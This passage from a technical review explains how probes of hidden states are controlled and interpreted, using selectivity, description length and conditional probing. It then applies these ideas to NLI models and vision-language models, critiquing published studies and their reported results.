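A random encoder may also score well because the test is too easy. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for probing words and phrases and found that many test items also occur in the training data. For example, looking up each phrase would correctly label 87 percent of the test items in a common dataset of names. After such items were removed from a dataset about dividing sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12 percent with BERT and by 25 percent with a randomly initialized BERT. Accuracy fell more with the random encoder in 11 of the 17 datasets. A trained encoder may therefore encode more than a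 random one even if the two get similar scores.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this while probing ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They added a control task with no linguistic content. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be labeled an adverb. The probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word from its vector and memorizing its label.

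They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorizing words. In a task to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size did slightly better on random labels (93.0 percent) than on the real ones (92.3 percent). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to limit a probe's capacity, but it did not reliably help, whereas using fewer hidden units did.

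Selectivity can also change a comparison between encoders. Linear probes had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and only 20.6 on an untrained LSTM. Their accuracies were 96.6 and 96.3 percent, which alone would suggest that ELMo's training achieved almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang infer from the difference in selectivity that the probe relied less on word identity when it used ELMo.

Selectivity rises when a representation makes words harder to identify, even if it encodes no more about parts of speech. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. Its method, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5 percent on a control task with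 randomly assigned parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same study had indicated the opposite.

A more complex probe can also be more selective than a simpler one. In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen and Gao (2022) probed for information that NLI requires. In one task, the premise is *The man is holding a saxophone* and the hypothesis is *The man is holding an instrument*. The probe must detect that "saxophone" corresponds to "instrument" and that "man" does not. With BERT's states, a linear probe scored 57.4 percent with a selectivity of 7.3, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 89.0 percent with a selectivity of 38.8. The linear probe apparently missed information that the states contain but that no single linear boundary can separate.

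Control tasks need something that recurs between training and test, such as a word. If every sentence in an NLI dataset got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and selectivity would be high for every probe. Researchers therefore have to decide what else a probe could memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

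One control in this study gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected something besides position. The average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

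### Description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two representations but need far more data or a more complex rule for one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this effort by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations.

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the method and explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, Alice can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions make the message short. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and sending him one would also take bits.

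The online code avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode and decode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. With *S* blocks, of which the first contains *t*₁ labels, the total is

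*L*_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ*ᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in block *i* + 1 | vectors in block *i* + 1)

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Each label enters the total before the probe has trained on it, so memorizing old labels helps only if they predict new ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences in two tenses, and the first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. With representation A, the probe gives each of the remaining 900 labels a probability of 0.9. Each of these needs 0.152 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. With representation B, the probe gives the next 400 labels a probability of only 0.6, so each needs 0.737 bits, and it reaches 0.9 for the last 500. The total is about 471 bits. Accuracy at the end of training would be the same for both, but the tense is much easier to extract from A.

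Voita and Titov report that description length is more informative and more stable than accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that ordinary accuracy is enough to tell trained encoders from random ones once repeated test items are removed. Their objection doesn't affect the use of description length to compare how easily a probe can extract a property. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), for example, still uses the online code.

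### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a representation's score and treat the difference as what the representation adds. This can miss new information. Suppose a probe can extract 0.6 bits about tense from the word vectors and 0.6 bits from a later layer, so the difference is zero. If the layer has lost some of the information in the word vectors but gained some from context, a probe with access to both might extract 0.8 bits, and the layer would add 0.2 bits.

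Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this addition directly. They train one probe on the baseline *B* joined to a vector of zeros, and another on *B* joined to the representation φ(*X*). The difference in their average loss estimates

*I*_V(φ(*X*) → *Y* | *B*) = *H*_V(*Y* | *B*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *B*, φ(*X*))

where *V* is now a family of probes. This is the formula for what the premise adds to the hypothesis, with the baseline in place of the hypothesis and a hidden state in place of the premise. Both probes have the baseline, so the representation earns nothing for repeating what the baseline already contains.

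Conditional probing suits BERT because its states at the hypothesis tokens combine information from the premise and the hypothesis. If a probe can predict "contradiction" from the state at *sleeping*, it may be relying only on that word's association with the label. The baseline could be BERT's state at *sleeping* when it is given only the hypothesis. Any further information about the label in the state produced from both sentences would probably come from the premise.

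### Encoding a property that can't help

These controls make it safer to claim that a state encodes a property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether encoding a property is evidence that the model uses it. They trained NLI models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help predict the label, and then probed for it.

For tense, they trained the models on the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past and, for comparison, on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only pairs in which the subjects or the objects, respectively, are singular. One model, CBOW, represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. The others are bidirectional LSTMs that average the states of all the words, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep only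 the last state. All the models encode the premise and the hypothesis separately. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. As in Conneau and colleagues' tasks, the words that determine the tested property in the test set did not appear in the probe's training set.

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. "Varied" means training on ordinary pairs and "constant" means training on pairs in which the property never changes.

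| Model | Tense, varied | Tense, constant | Subject, varied | Subject, constant | Object, varied | Object, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest value | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe's 82 percent accuracy on tense is not evidence that an NLI model uses tense, because the probe was about as accurate on models that had no reason to use it.

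The training data were not perfectly constant in tense. The rules that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89 percent of the time, and they applied only to the main verb, so the tense of other verbs could still vary. But any useful variation in tense that remained was much smaller than in ordinary data, and the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

Ravichander and colleagues suspected that the pretrained word vectors were responsible. They trained the models on all of MultiNLI, starting from either pretrained or random word vectors. With random vectors, probe accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent for CBOW and from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for the averaging LSTM, while the models' NLI accuracy fell by only about 5 and 7 points. Most of the information about tense had therefore come from pretraining the word vectors rather than from training on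 NLI.

In a repeat of the constant-tense experiment with random word vectors, CBOW's probe accuracy was 61.3 percent after training on varied tense and 61.4 percent after training on constant tense, both still above chance. NLI training may not explain even this remaining accuracy. Random vectors also distinguish one word from another, so a probe could learn on its own that sentences with "was" are usually in the past tense.

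### A letter that carries no information

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which they controlled every character. The premise and the hypothesis are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the premise "entails" the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. For example, *a* entails *ab* but not *ba*. This is a form of XOR, so neither string alone determines the answer. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at a random position after the first letter, following one of four rules:

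- **Noise:** into a random half of the strings.
- **Uncorrelated:** into premises that begin with *a*.
- **Partial:** into premises and hypotheses that begin with *a*.
- **Full:** into both strings whenever the premise entails the hypothesis.

A model can solve the task under the last rule just by detecting *c*, but *c* is useless under the first. They trained an LSTM on 20,000 pairs of each kind and probed its string vectors for the presence of *c*. The probe did considerably better than chance in all four cases, including the one where *c* was pure noise.

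When the researchers varied the LSTM between 10 and 600 units, its accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe recovered *c* less reliably from smaller representations. A larger probe did not necessarily do better, so the probe's capacity doesn't explain the result. A network larger than the task requires seems to keep information about its input that training does not push it to discard.

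### Positive and negative results

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. A positive result doesn't show whether the property is in the state because the task requires it, because the word vectors already encoded it, or because it remained there by accident. But if the property is truly absent from a state, no later layer that depends only on that state can use it.

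The argument is strongest for models that encode the two sentences separately. Their classifier receives only the two sentence vectors, so if neither vector encodes tense, the answer can't depend on tense. In BERT, a property missing from one token's state may still affect the answer through another token's state.

A failed probe doesn't establish that the property is absent, because the probe may have been too weak. In another of Chen and Gao's tasks, the probe must decide to whom "he" refers in *The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash*. With RoBERTa-large's states, a linear probe scored 49.8 percent, about the same as with random word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer scored 88.6 percent, with a selectivity of 39.3. Someone who had tried only the linear probe would have wrongly reported that the states don't encode what the pronoun refers to. A negative result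 is persuasive only if several probes fail, including ones at least as powerful as the layers that follow the state.

Ravichander and colleagues recommend testing whether a model uses a property by suppressing the property and measuring the model's accuracy on its task. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model didn't need the property. If accuracy falls, the property may have mattered, or suppressing it may have damaged something else. Amnesic probing later developed this idea.

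### Separable states and wrong answers

Two studies from 2025 probed NLI models for the correct label on items that the models get wrong. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models on MultiNLI and took the final state at the marker that starts the input, from which BERT computes its answer. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a new linear classifier on this state for each of several test sets. One set, HANS, has 30,000 artificial pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, *The doctors visited the lawyer* doesn't entail *The lawyer visited the doctors*. Another set tests reasoning about numbers.

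| Test set | BERT's own classifier (%) | New linear classifier (%) | New classifier, shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.3 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numbers | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |

On HANS, BERT labeled most pairs as entailment, so it got 97.7 percent of the entailed pairs right but only 32.4 percent of the others. Yet a linear boundary separated the two kinds of pair almost perfectly. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder captures the relevant information and that the boundaries of BERT's own classifier are in the wrong place for these datasets.

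This evidence is stronger if they tested the linear classifier on items it hadn't trained on. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to *d* + 1 points in general position into any two groups. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so a linear classifier could perfectly separate 769 of them even if their labels were random. With 30,000 pairs, perfect separation is no longer guaranteed, but testing on the training items would still inflate the score.

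The paper mentions held-out data but describes no split. Its results with shuffled labels allow a check. If *n* items have random labels, half of each kind, a linear classifier fitted by least squares gets a share of about

Φ(√(*d* / (*n* − *d*)))

of those same items right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For HANS, with *d* = 768 and *n* = 30,000, this is 56.4 percent. Delbari and Pilehvar report 56.2, while the expected score on unseen items would be 50. A similar calculation for three labels and the roughly 9,800 items of a MultiNLI validation set gives 48 percent, which is also what they report, against 33 percent on unseen items. The scores for shuffled labels therefore almost certainly come from the items used for fitting.

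The scores for the real labels are harder to interpret. On MultiNLI, the new classifier did 2 points worse than BERT's own. A classifier tested on its own training items would normally do at least as well, so these scores may come from held-out items after all. The conclusion for HANS is the same either way, because fitting raises the score for random labels by only about 6 points there, which can't account for a score of 95.6 percent. The conclusion for the set about numbers is less certain, because the score for shuffled labels is well above a third.

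Even a score on properly held-out items wouldn't show what the new classifier detects. The HANS pairs come from templates, and some templates always have the same label. *Before the actor slept, the senator ran* entails *The actor slept*, while *If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist* does not. A classifier can separate these two cases by detecting "before" or "if", which BERT's states surely encode, so its success isn't evidence that they also encode what follows from the premise. The set about numbers may have similar cues in phrases such as "more than". Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, but keeping whole templates out of the training items would, just as Conneau and colleagues used different verbs for training and testing.

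Delbari and Pilehvar do have evidence that labels aren't always easy to separate. As they fine-tuned BERT on more of MultiNLI, the HANS labels became easier to separate. When they instead fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrased questions and tested it on PAWS, a difficult set of paraphrases, a linear classifier scored only 61.4 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for shuffled labels. Fine-tuning on NLI evidently changes BERT's states in a way that helps a classifier separate the HANS labels. The reason could be that the states encode whether one sentence follows from another, or that they encode differences between the templates more clearly.

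### When shortcuts appear during fine-tuning

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, followed a larger version of BERT through fine-tuning on 25 to 16,000 MultiNLI examples. They turned each item into a question, such as whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and gave the model one copy with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a linear probe (logistic regression) to recover the correct answer from the model's next-to-last-layer states, which they split into training and test sets. The split was essential because each run used 2,000 examples and the states have 1,024 dimensions. A linear boundary can fit more than half of all possible two-group labelings of that many points in general position.

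They also used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe that trains without labels. It looks for a direction in the states along which the "yes" and "no" copies of an item get opposite truth values. The table gives both probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Logistic regression, MultiNLI | Logistic regression, HANS | CCS, MultiNLI | CCS, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
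| 25 | 59 | 67 | 52 | 53 |
| 100 | 58 | 68 | 53 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 53 |
| 8,000 | 73 | 58 | 70 | 51 |
| 16,000 | 86 | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| 8,000 from MultiNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83 | 83 | 84 | 65 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measure the model's reliance on shortcuts by how far the score on MultiNLI exceeds the score on HANS, where shortcuts based on shared words fail. Before fine-tuning, logistic regression on the model's sentence representations scored 59 percent on MultiNLI and 61 percent on HANS, so by this measure the pretrained model has no shortcuts. They emerge somewhere above 1,000 fine-tuning examples, mainly in the last five of BERT's 24 layers. Adding HANS pairs to the fine-tuning data removes the gap for logistic regression.

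The gap is only indirect evidence of a shortcut. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI could make MultiNLI's labels easier to recover than those of a different dataset, and adding HANS to the training data would then close the gap for the same reason. The HANS score also fell to 58 percent after 8,000 examples and rose to 72 percent after 16,000, which doesn't look like a model relying more and more on a shortcut. The researchers found the fall hard to explain and note that it was smaller in the last layer.

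After fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, the model's own answers on HANS were still close to chance, but logistic regression recovered the label from its states for 72 percent of held-out items. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the shortcuts had not completely overridden the relevant information in the states. They also caution that the success of logistic regression may partly reflect what the probe learned, because CCS, which can't learn from labels, stayed near chance on HANS. However, CCS was unreliable, and its accuracy on MultiNLI after 16,000 examples ranged from 52 to 88 percent between runs.

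The HANS scores of 72 and 95.6 percent aren't directly comparable, because Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned on about 25 times as many pairs and may have fitted their classifier to the test items. In both studies, a probe recovered correct labels for many items that the model got wrong. Unless the training and test items came from different templates, the probe may have done this by detecting the template.

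## Probing question-answering models for the image and the question

An image passes through several parts of a VLM before it can affect the answer, and researchers can probe the states at each part. Recent studies usually compare what a probe recovers with what the model answers. The probe often does far better, as probes did for the NLI models that failed on HANS. But the probe often has an easier task than the model, so part of the gap may be unrelated to how the model uses the image.

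### Where to probe

Suppose a VLM answers "green" about a red traffic light. The table lists four sites where a probe could look for the red.

| Site | Its states depend on | If a probe recovers "red" | If a probe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The image | The encoder captured the color | The encoder missed the color, or the probe did |
| Projection | The image | The color reached the language model | The projection lost the color or made it harder to read |
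| Image tokens in the language model | The image and any text before it | Later tokens could draw on the color | The language model lost the color or changed its form |
| Last prompt token | The image and the question | The color reached the state that starts the answer | The color didn't get this far, or the probe missed it |

In most current VLMs, only the last of these sites contains anything about the question, so a probe there may get the answer from the question alone, as with "What color is the banana?" A good baseline for conditional probing is the same token's state in a run without the image. When the image is present, the model also computes the first word of its answer from the state at this site, so a probe should easily recover the correct answer whenever the model is right, and only the model's errors are informative.

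The order of the sites also affects how to interpret the probe results. The projection receives only the encoder's output, so it can't contain anything about the image that the encoder missed. If a probe fails at the encoder but succeeds at the projection, the encoder probe was too weak. The image tokens' states in the final layer don't affect the answer, because the model computes it from the last position. A probe that succeeds only on those states isn't evidence that the model could have used the information.

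Some information about the image passes through the words of the question. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that vision-language models store global information about the image in the hidden states of prompt words such as "describe the image". Probes of the image tokens can't detect a failure in those states.

### Image encoders compared with whole models

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested whether VLMs do as well on visual tasks as their own image encoders. Of the four encoders they used, CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, DINOv2 on images alone, and the fourth on classifying photos. Each VLM combined one of these encoders, with its weights unchanged, with the language model Vicuna.

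In three of the six tasks, the model must match a point in one image to a point in another. The first image has one dot and the second has four, labeled A to D. The model must pick the dot on the same point of the scene (low-level matching), on the corresponding part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), or on a part with the same function, such as a handle (affordance). To get an answer directly from the encoder without any training, the researchers compared the vector of the patch under the first dot with the vectors under the other four and chose the most similar. Another task is to decide which of two boxed objects is closer. For this, they trained a small network on another dataset to produce a depth map from the encoder's features. The last two tasks are to find the image that shows a different object and to pick which of two images matches another in art style.

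The table averages their results over the four encoders, in percent.

| Task | Number of options | Direct readout | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 4 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 4 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Affordance | 4 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Depth order | 2 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Different object | 3 or 4 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
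| Art style | 2 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |

The readout beat the VLM by 15 to 45 points, and real images hardly helped the VLMs. On art style, real images raised accuracy by 7 points, but only to chance. The VLMs also chose each letter about as often with a blank image as with a real one. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that VLMs ignore images, but it is weak evidence, because a model can change many individual answers and still choose "A" equally often. The accuracies are stronger evidence that any changes the images made to the answers were of little use.

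The researchers then applied the same readouts to the projection and to the image tokens at each layer of the language model, and the readouts generally still worked. The sharpest declines, for DINOv2's features on affordance and art style, came in the final layer, where the image tokens no longer affect the answer. Adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt, trained on 1,000 examples of the task, helped only a little. *Hidden in plain sight* also reports that fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projection.

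Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. Their results are good evidence that the information survives, but weaker evidence about why the models don't use it. The readout had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the location of every dot and the rule for comparing them. The VLM had to find the dots, read their labels and work out from the prompt what to compare. The researchers also describe the language model as frozen during the original VLM training. If so, it never adapted to images, which would help explain why fine-tuning it helped most. But they found the same kind of gap in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model.

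DINOv2 had the most accurate readout on five of the six tasks, but the vision-language model (VLM) built on it was not the best on any of them. On low-level matching, accuracy fell from 81.9 percent for the readout to 17.0 percent for the VLM. A VLM's score is therefore an unreliable measure of what its encoder represents.

### Naming, counting and locating objects

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, probed more sites on simpler tasks. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projection and the language model, averaging the vectors at each site, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. The table shows two of their seven models. "Breeds and species" is the average over a dog dataset and a bird dataset, and the counting images each contain one to four objects. All figures are percentages.

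| Task and model | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Language model output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects, InstructBLIP | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 84.0 |
| Common objects, LLaVA-NeXT | 98.6 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| Breeds and species, InstructBLIP | 92.9 | 93.3 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
| Breeds and species, LLaVA-NeXT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 30.0 | 24.5 |
| Counting, InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
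| Counting, LLaVA-NeXT | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The projection loses little, and the large drop on breeds and species occurs within the language model. A probe on the language model's output also did poorly on these categories. In the traffic-light case, the color reaches the last step and the model still outputs "green", but breed information seems not to reach the output in a form that a linear probe can recover from an average over tokens.

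The probes learned from labeled photos of each breed, while the VLM had to already know which name goes with which appearance. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned fine-grained dog breeds. CLIP, which has no language model and presumably picked the name whose vector best matched the image, scored 77.5 percent without training on these datasets, compared with 94.5 percent for a probe on its features. This 17-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the labeled photos helped. LLaVA-NeXT's gap is 66 points, so the lack of labeled examples probably explains only part of its failure. A larger language model also answered more accurately from similar features. On the dog dataset, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 31.0 percent with 7 billion parameters to 49.4 percent with 34 billion, while the projection probe stayed at about 87 percent.

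The pattern reversed for questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. The written answers were correct more often than the encoder and projection probes, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that VLMs need better encoders for spatial tasks. But the language model receives information about the image only through the projection. If its answers are more accurate than a probe on the projection, the probe must have missed information, unless the answers could be guessed from the questions alone. The probe probably missed it because the researchers averaged the patch vectors before probing, which removes much of the information about where each object is.

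### When the image and the caption disagree

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four 7-billion-parameter VLMs images with captions that contradicted them, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". The prompt asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Across five datasets, accuracy was almost always lower than when the model received only the source it had to report, and most wrong answers came from the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when the prompt asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL did the reverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photos.

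On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photos, one linear probe recovered the object in the image and another recovered the object in the caption. Both were highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the prompt asked about. A third probe detected whether the two sources agreed, and its accuracy approached 100 percent in the final layers. The models' states encoded both sources and whether they conflicted, so a lack of this information didn't cause the models' failures.

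Hua and colleagues then grouped the states into as many clusters as there were classes and measured how well the clusters matched the image labels and the caption labels. On Pascal VOC, where Qwen2.5-VL did well, its states clustered by the source the prompt asked about. On CIFAR-100, they clustered by the caption even when the prompt asked about the image. Across all models, datasets and prompts, answers were more accurate when the clusters matched the requested source more closely than the other one (a correlation of 0.94).

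A model has to encode which source the prompt asked for as well as what each source contains. The states at the word "image" or "caption" in the prompt trivially encode the request. The clusters are evidence about whether the request has affected the states that encode the two objects. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it uses final-layer states. If these states come from the position where the answer starts, they will cluster by the answer the model is about to give, so they would match the requested source whenever the model is right.

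Hua and colleagues also scaled the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Amplifying one head in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-VL made the model's answers more accurate on nearly all the datasets, both when the prompt asked about the image and when it asked about the caption. To promote the right source in both cases, the head must depend on which one the prompt asks about. Compared with the clusters, this is better evidence that the model encodes the request and that stronger use of it can change the answer.

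### How many errors have encoded evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a vision-language model's states contain the evidence for the right answer when the model answers incorrectly. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photos with questions about the color, material or shape of an object. Each prompt listed the possible answers, for example eleven colors.

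Their probe, VELens, uses the language model's own vocabulary. The model normally applies its output layer to the last token to score every possible next word. VELens applies the same layer to the image tokens within a box around the object, at every layer of the language model. It then checks how high the correct word ranks among its competitors. At layer *l*, the score of image token *k* is

*sₗ*(*k*) = share of competing words that rank below the correct word

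Suppose that at one token on the traffic light, "orange" ranks 25th in the vocabulary, "red" 40th and the other nine colors lower. Nine of the ten other colors rank below "red", so the score is 0.9. The real calculation includes several spellings of each word. VELens averages the scores within the box to get one number per layer. A logistic regression then uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether the states contain evidence for "red". It learns from examples in which people marked an attribute as present or absent.

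To answer the question, a model must also find the object. The best probe for this measured attention from the object's name in the question to image tokens inside and outside the box. The researchers count the evidence as encoded only if they detect both the object and the correct attribute. The combined probe had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A standard linear probe was nearly as good as VELens at detecting attributes in Qwen, but VELens also worked for attributes missing from its training data.

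They detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

A probe can be wrong in both directions, so the researchers derived bounds on the true share, *μ*. They made two altered copies of each image that leave the correct answer unchanged. One copy degrades the object with noise, and the other highlights it by blurring the surroundings. Among the model's errors, let *d* be the share of original images on which the probe is positive, *n* the share of degraded copies on which it is negative, and *p* the share of highlighted copies on which it is positive. Then

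1 − (1 − *d*)/*n* ≤ *μ* ≤ *d*/*p*

The theorem rests on an assumption they call probe dominance, which has two parts:

- When the original states lack the evidence, the probe is negative at least as often as it is on the degraded copies.
- When the original states contain the evidence, the probe is positive at least as often as it is on the highlighted copies.

A share 1 − *μ* of the errors lack the evidence, and by assumption the probe is negative on at least a share *n* of these. The total share of negatives, 1 − *d*, is therefore at least (1 − *μ*)*n*, which rearranges to the lower bound. Similarly, *d* is at least *μp*, which gives the upper bound.

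Suppose the probe is positive on 70 percent of the errors, negative on 80 percent of the degraded copies and positive on 90 percent of the highlighted copies. The share of errors with encoded evidence is then at least 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 62.5 percent and at most 0.70/0.90 = 77.8 percent.

The actual lower bounds are 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. The upper bounds are not very informative, because highlighting barely changed what the probe detected. For LLaVA, the detection rate rose only from 86.5 to 88.8 percent.

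The lower bound depends on the assumption about missing evidence, which nobody can check directly because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. LLaVA's figures imply that the probe was negative on about 69 percent of the noisy copies. If it were negative on only 50 percent of the errors that lack evidence, the lower bound would be 1 − 0.156/0.50, or 69 percent. At 30 percent, the bound would be 48 percent. The probe could be negative less often on these errors than on the noisy copies if it found "yellow" in the states for a banana because they encode "banana" rather than the color in the photo. Noise would hide the banana too, so the noisy copies wouldn't reveal the problem. But a VLM would usually answer "yellow" correctly in such a case, so these cases should be uncommon among its errors.

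A greater difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. In the traffic-light example, "red" scores 0.9, although "orange" ranks above it. If that score is high enough to count as evidence for "red" and the VLM answers "orange", the error is classed as a failure to use the evidence. But the model may have used its states, which favored the wrong color.

The answer key is also crude. The researchers reduced 61 color terms to eleven and 20 shape terms to five, so off-white counts as gray and an octagonal object counts as triangular. A VLM that answers differently is marked wrong, while the probe is trained on labels that follow the key. Chandhok and colleagues' probes had a similar advantage on dog breeds. This advantage could inflate the share of errors with apparent evidence.

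Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the models could make better use of the evidence. At every layer, they multiplied the attention from text tokens to the object by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12 percent of the others, but it made about 5 percent of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had detected evidence suggests that it detects something the model can use. Still, about three quarters of those errors remained, so either more attention isn't enough or the evidence was not as good as the probe's results suggested. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu (2026) found that highlighting the relevant region also raised accuracy in several families of VLMs, including Gemma and InternVL.

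### Probing for mirages

Asadi and colleagues studied mirages by removing the image. *Mirage Probes* asks whether models also answer without using an image they are given, and whether this can be detected from their hidden states. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the study uses a proxy label that compares responses to the same question with and without the image. If the answers are the same and the wording is similar, the response with the image counts as mirage-like. If the model says it can't answer without the image, the response with the image counts as non-mirage. The study leaves out all other cases.

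The proxy can mislabel a response, because a model may examine an X-ray carefully and reach the same answer it would have guessed.

A probe could also predict these labels from the topic of the question. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model rephrase each question four times. They trained probes on contrastive pairs, in which one wording of a question led to a mirage-like response and another led to a non-mirage response. Both members of a pair have the same image and nearly the same question.

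One probe uses the states from a single run, and another uses the difference between the states with and without the image. A Naive Bayes classifier uses the words of the response. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on the pairs, with the probes reading the hidden states between layers. The test sets have equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50.

| Model and benchmark | Single run | Difference between runs | Words of the response |
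|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 97.4 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

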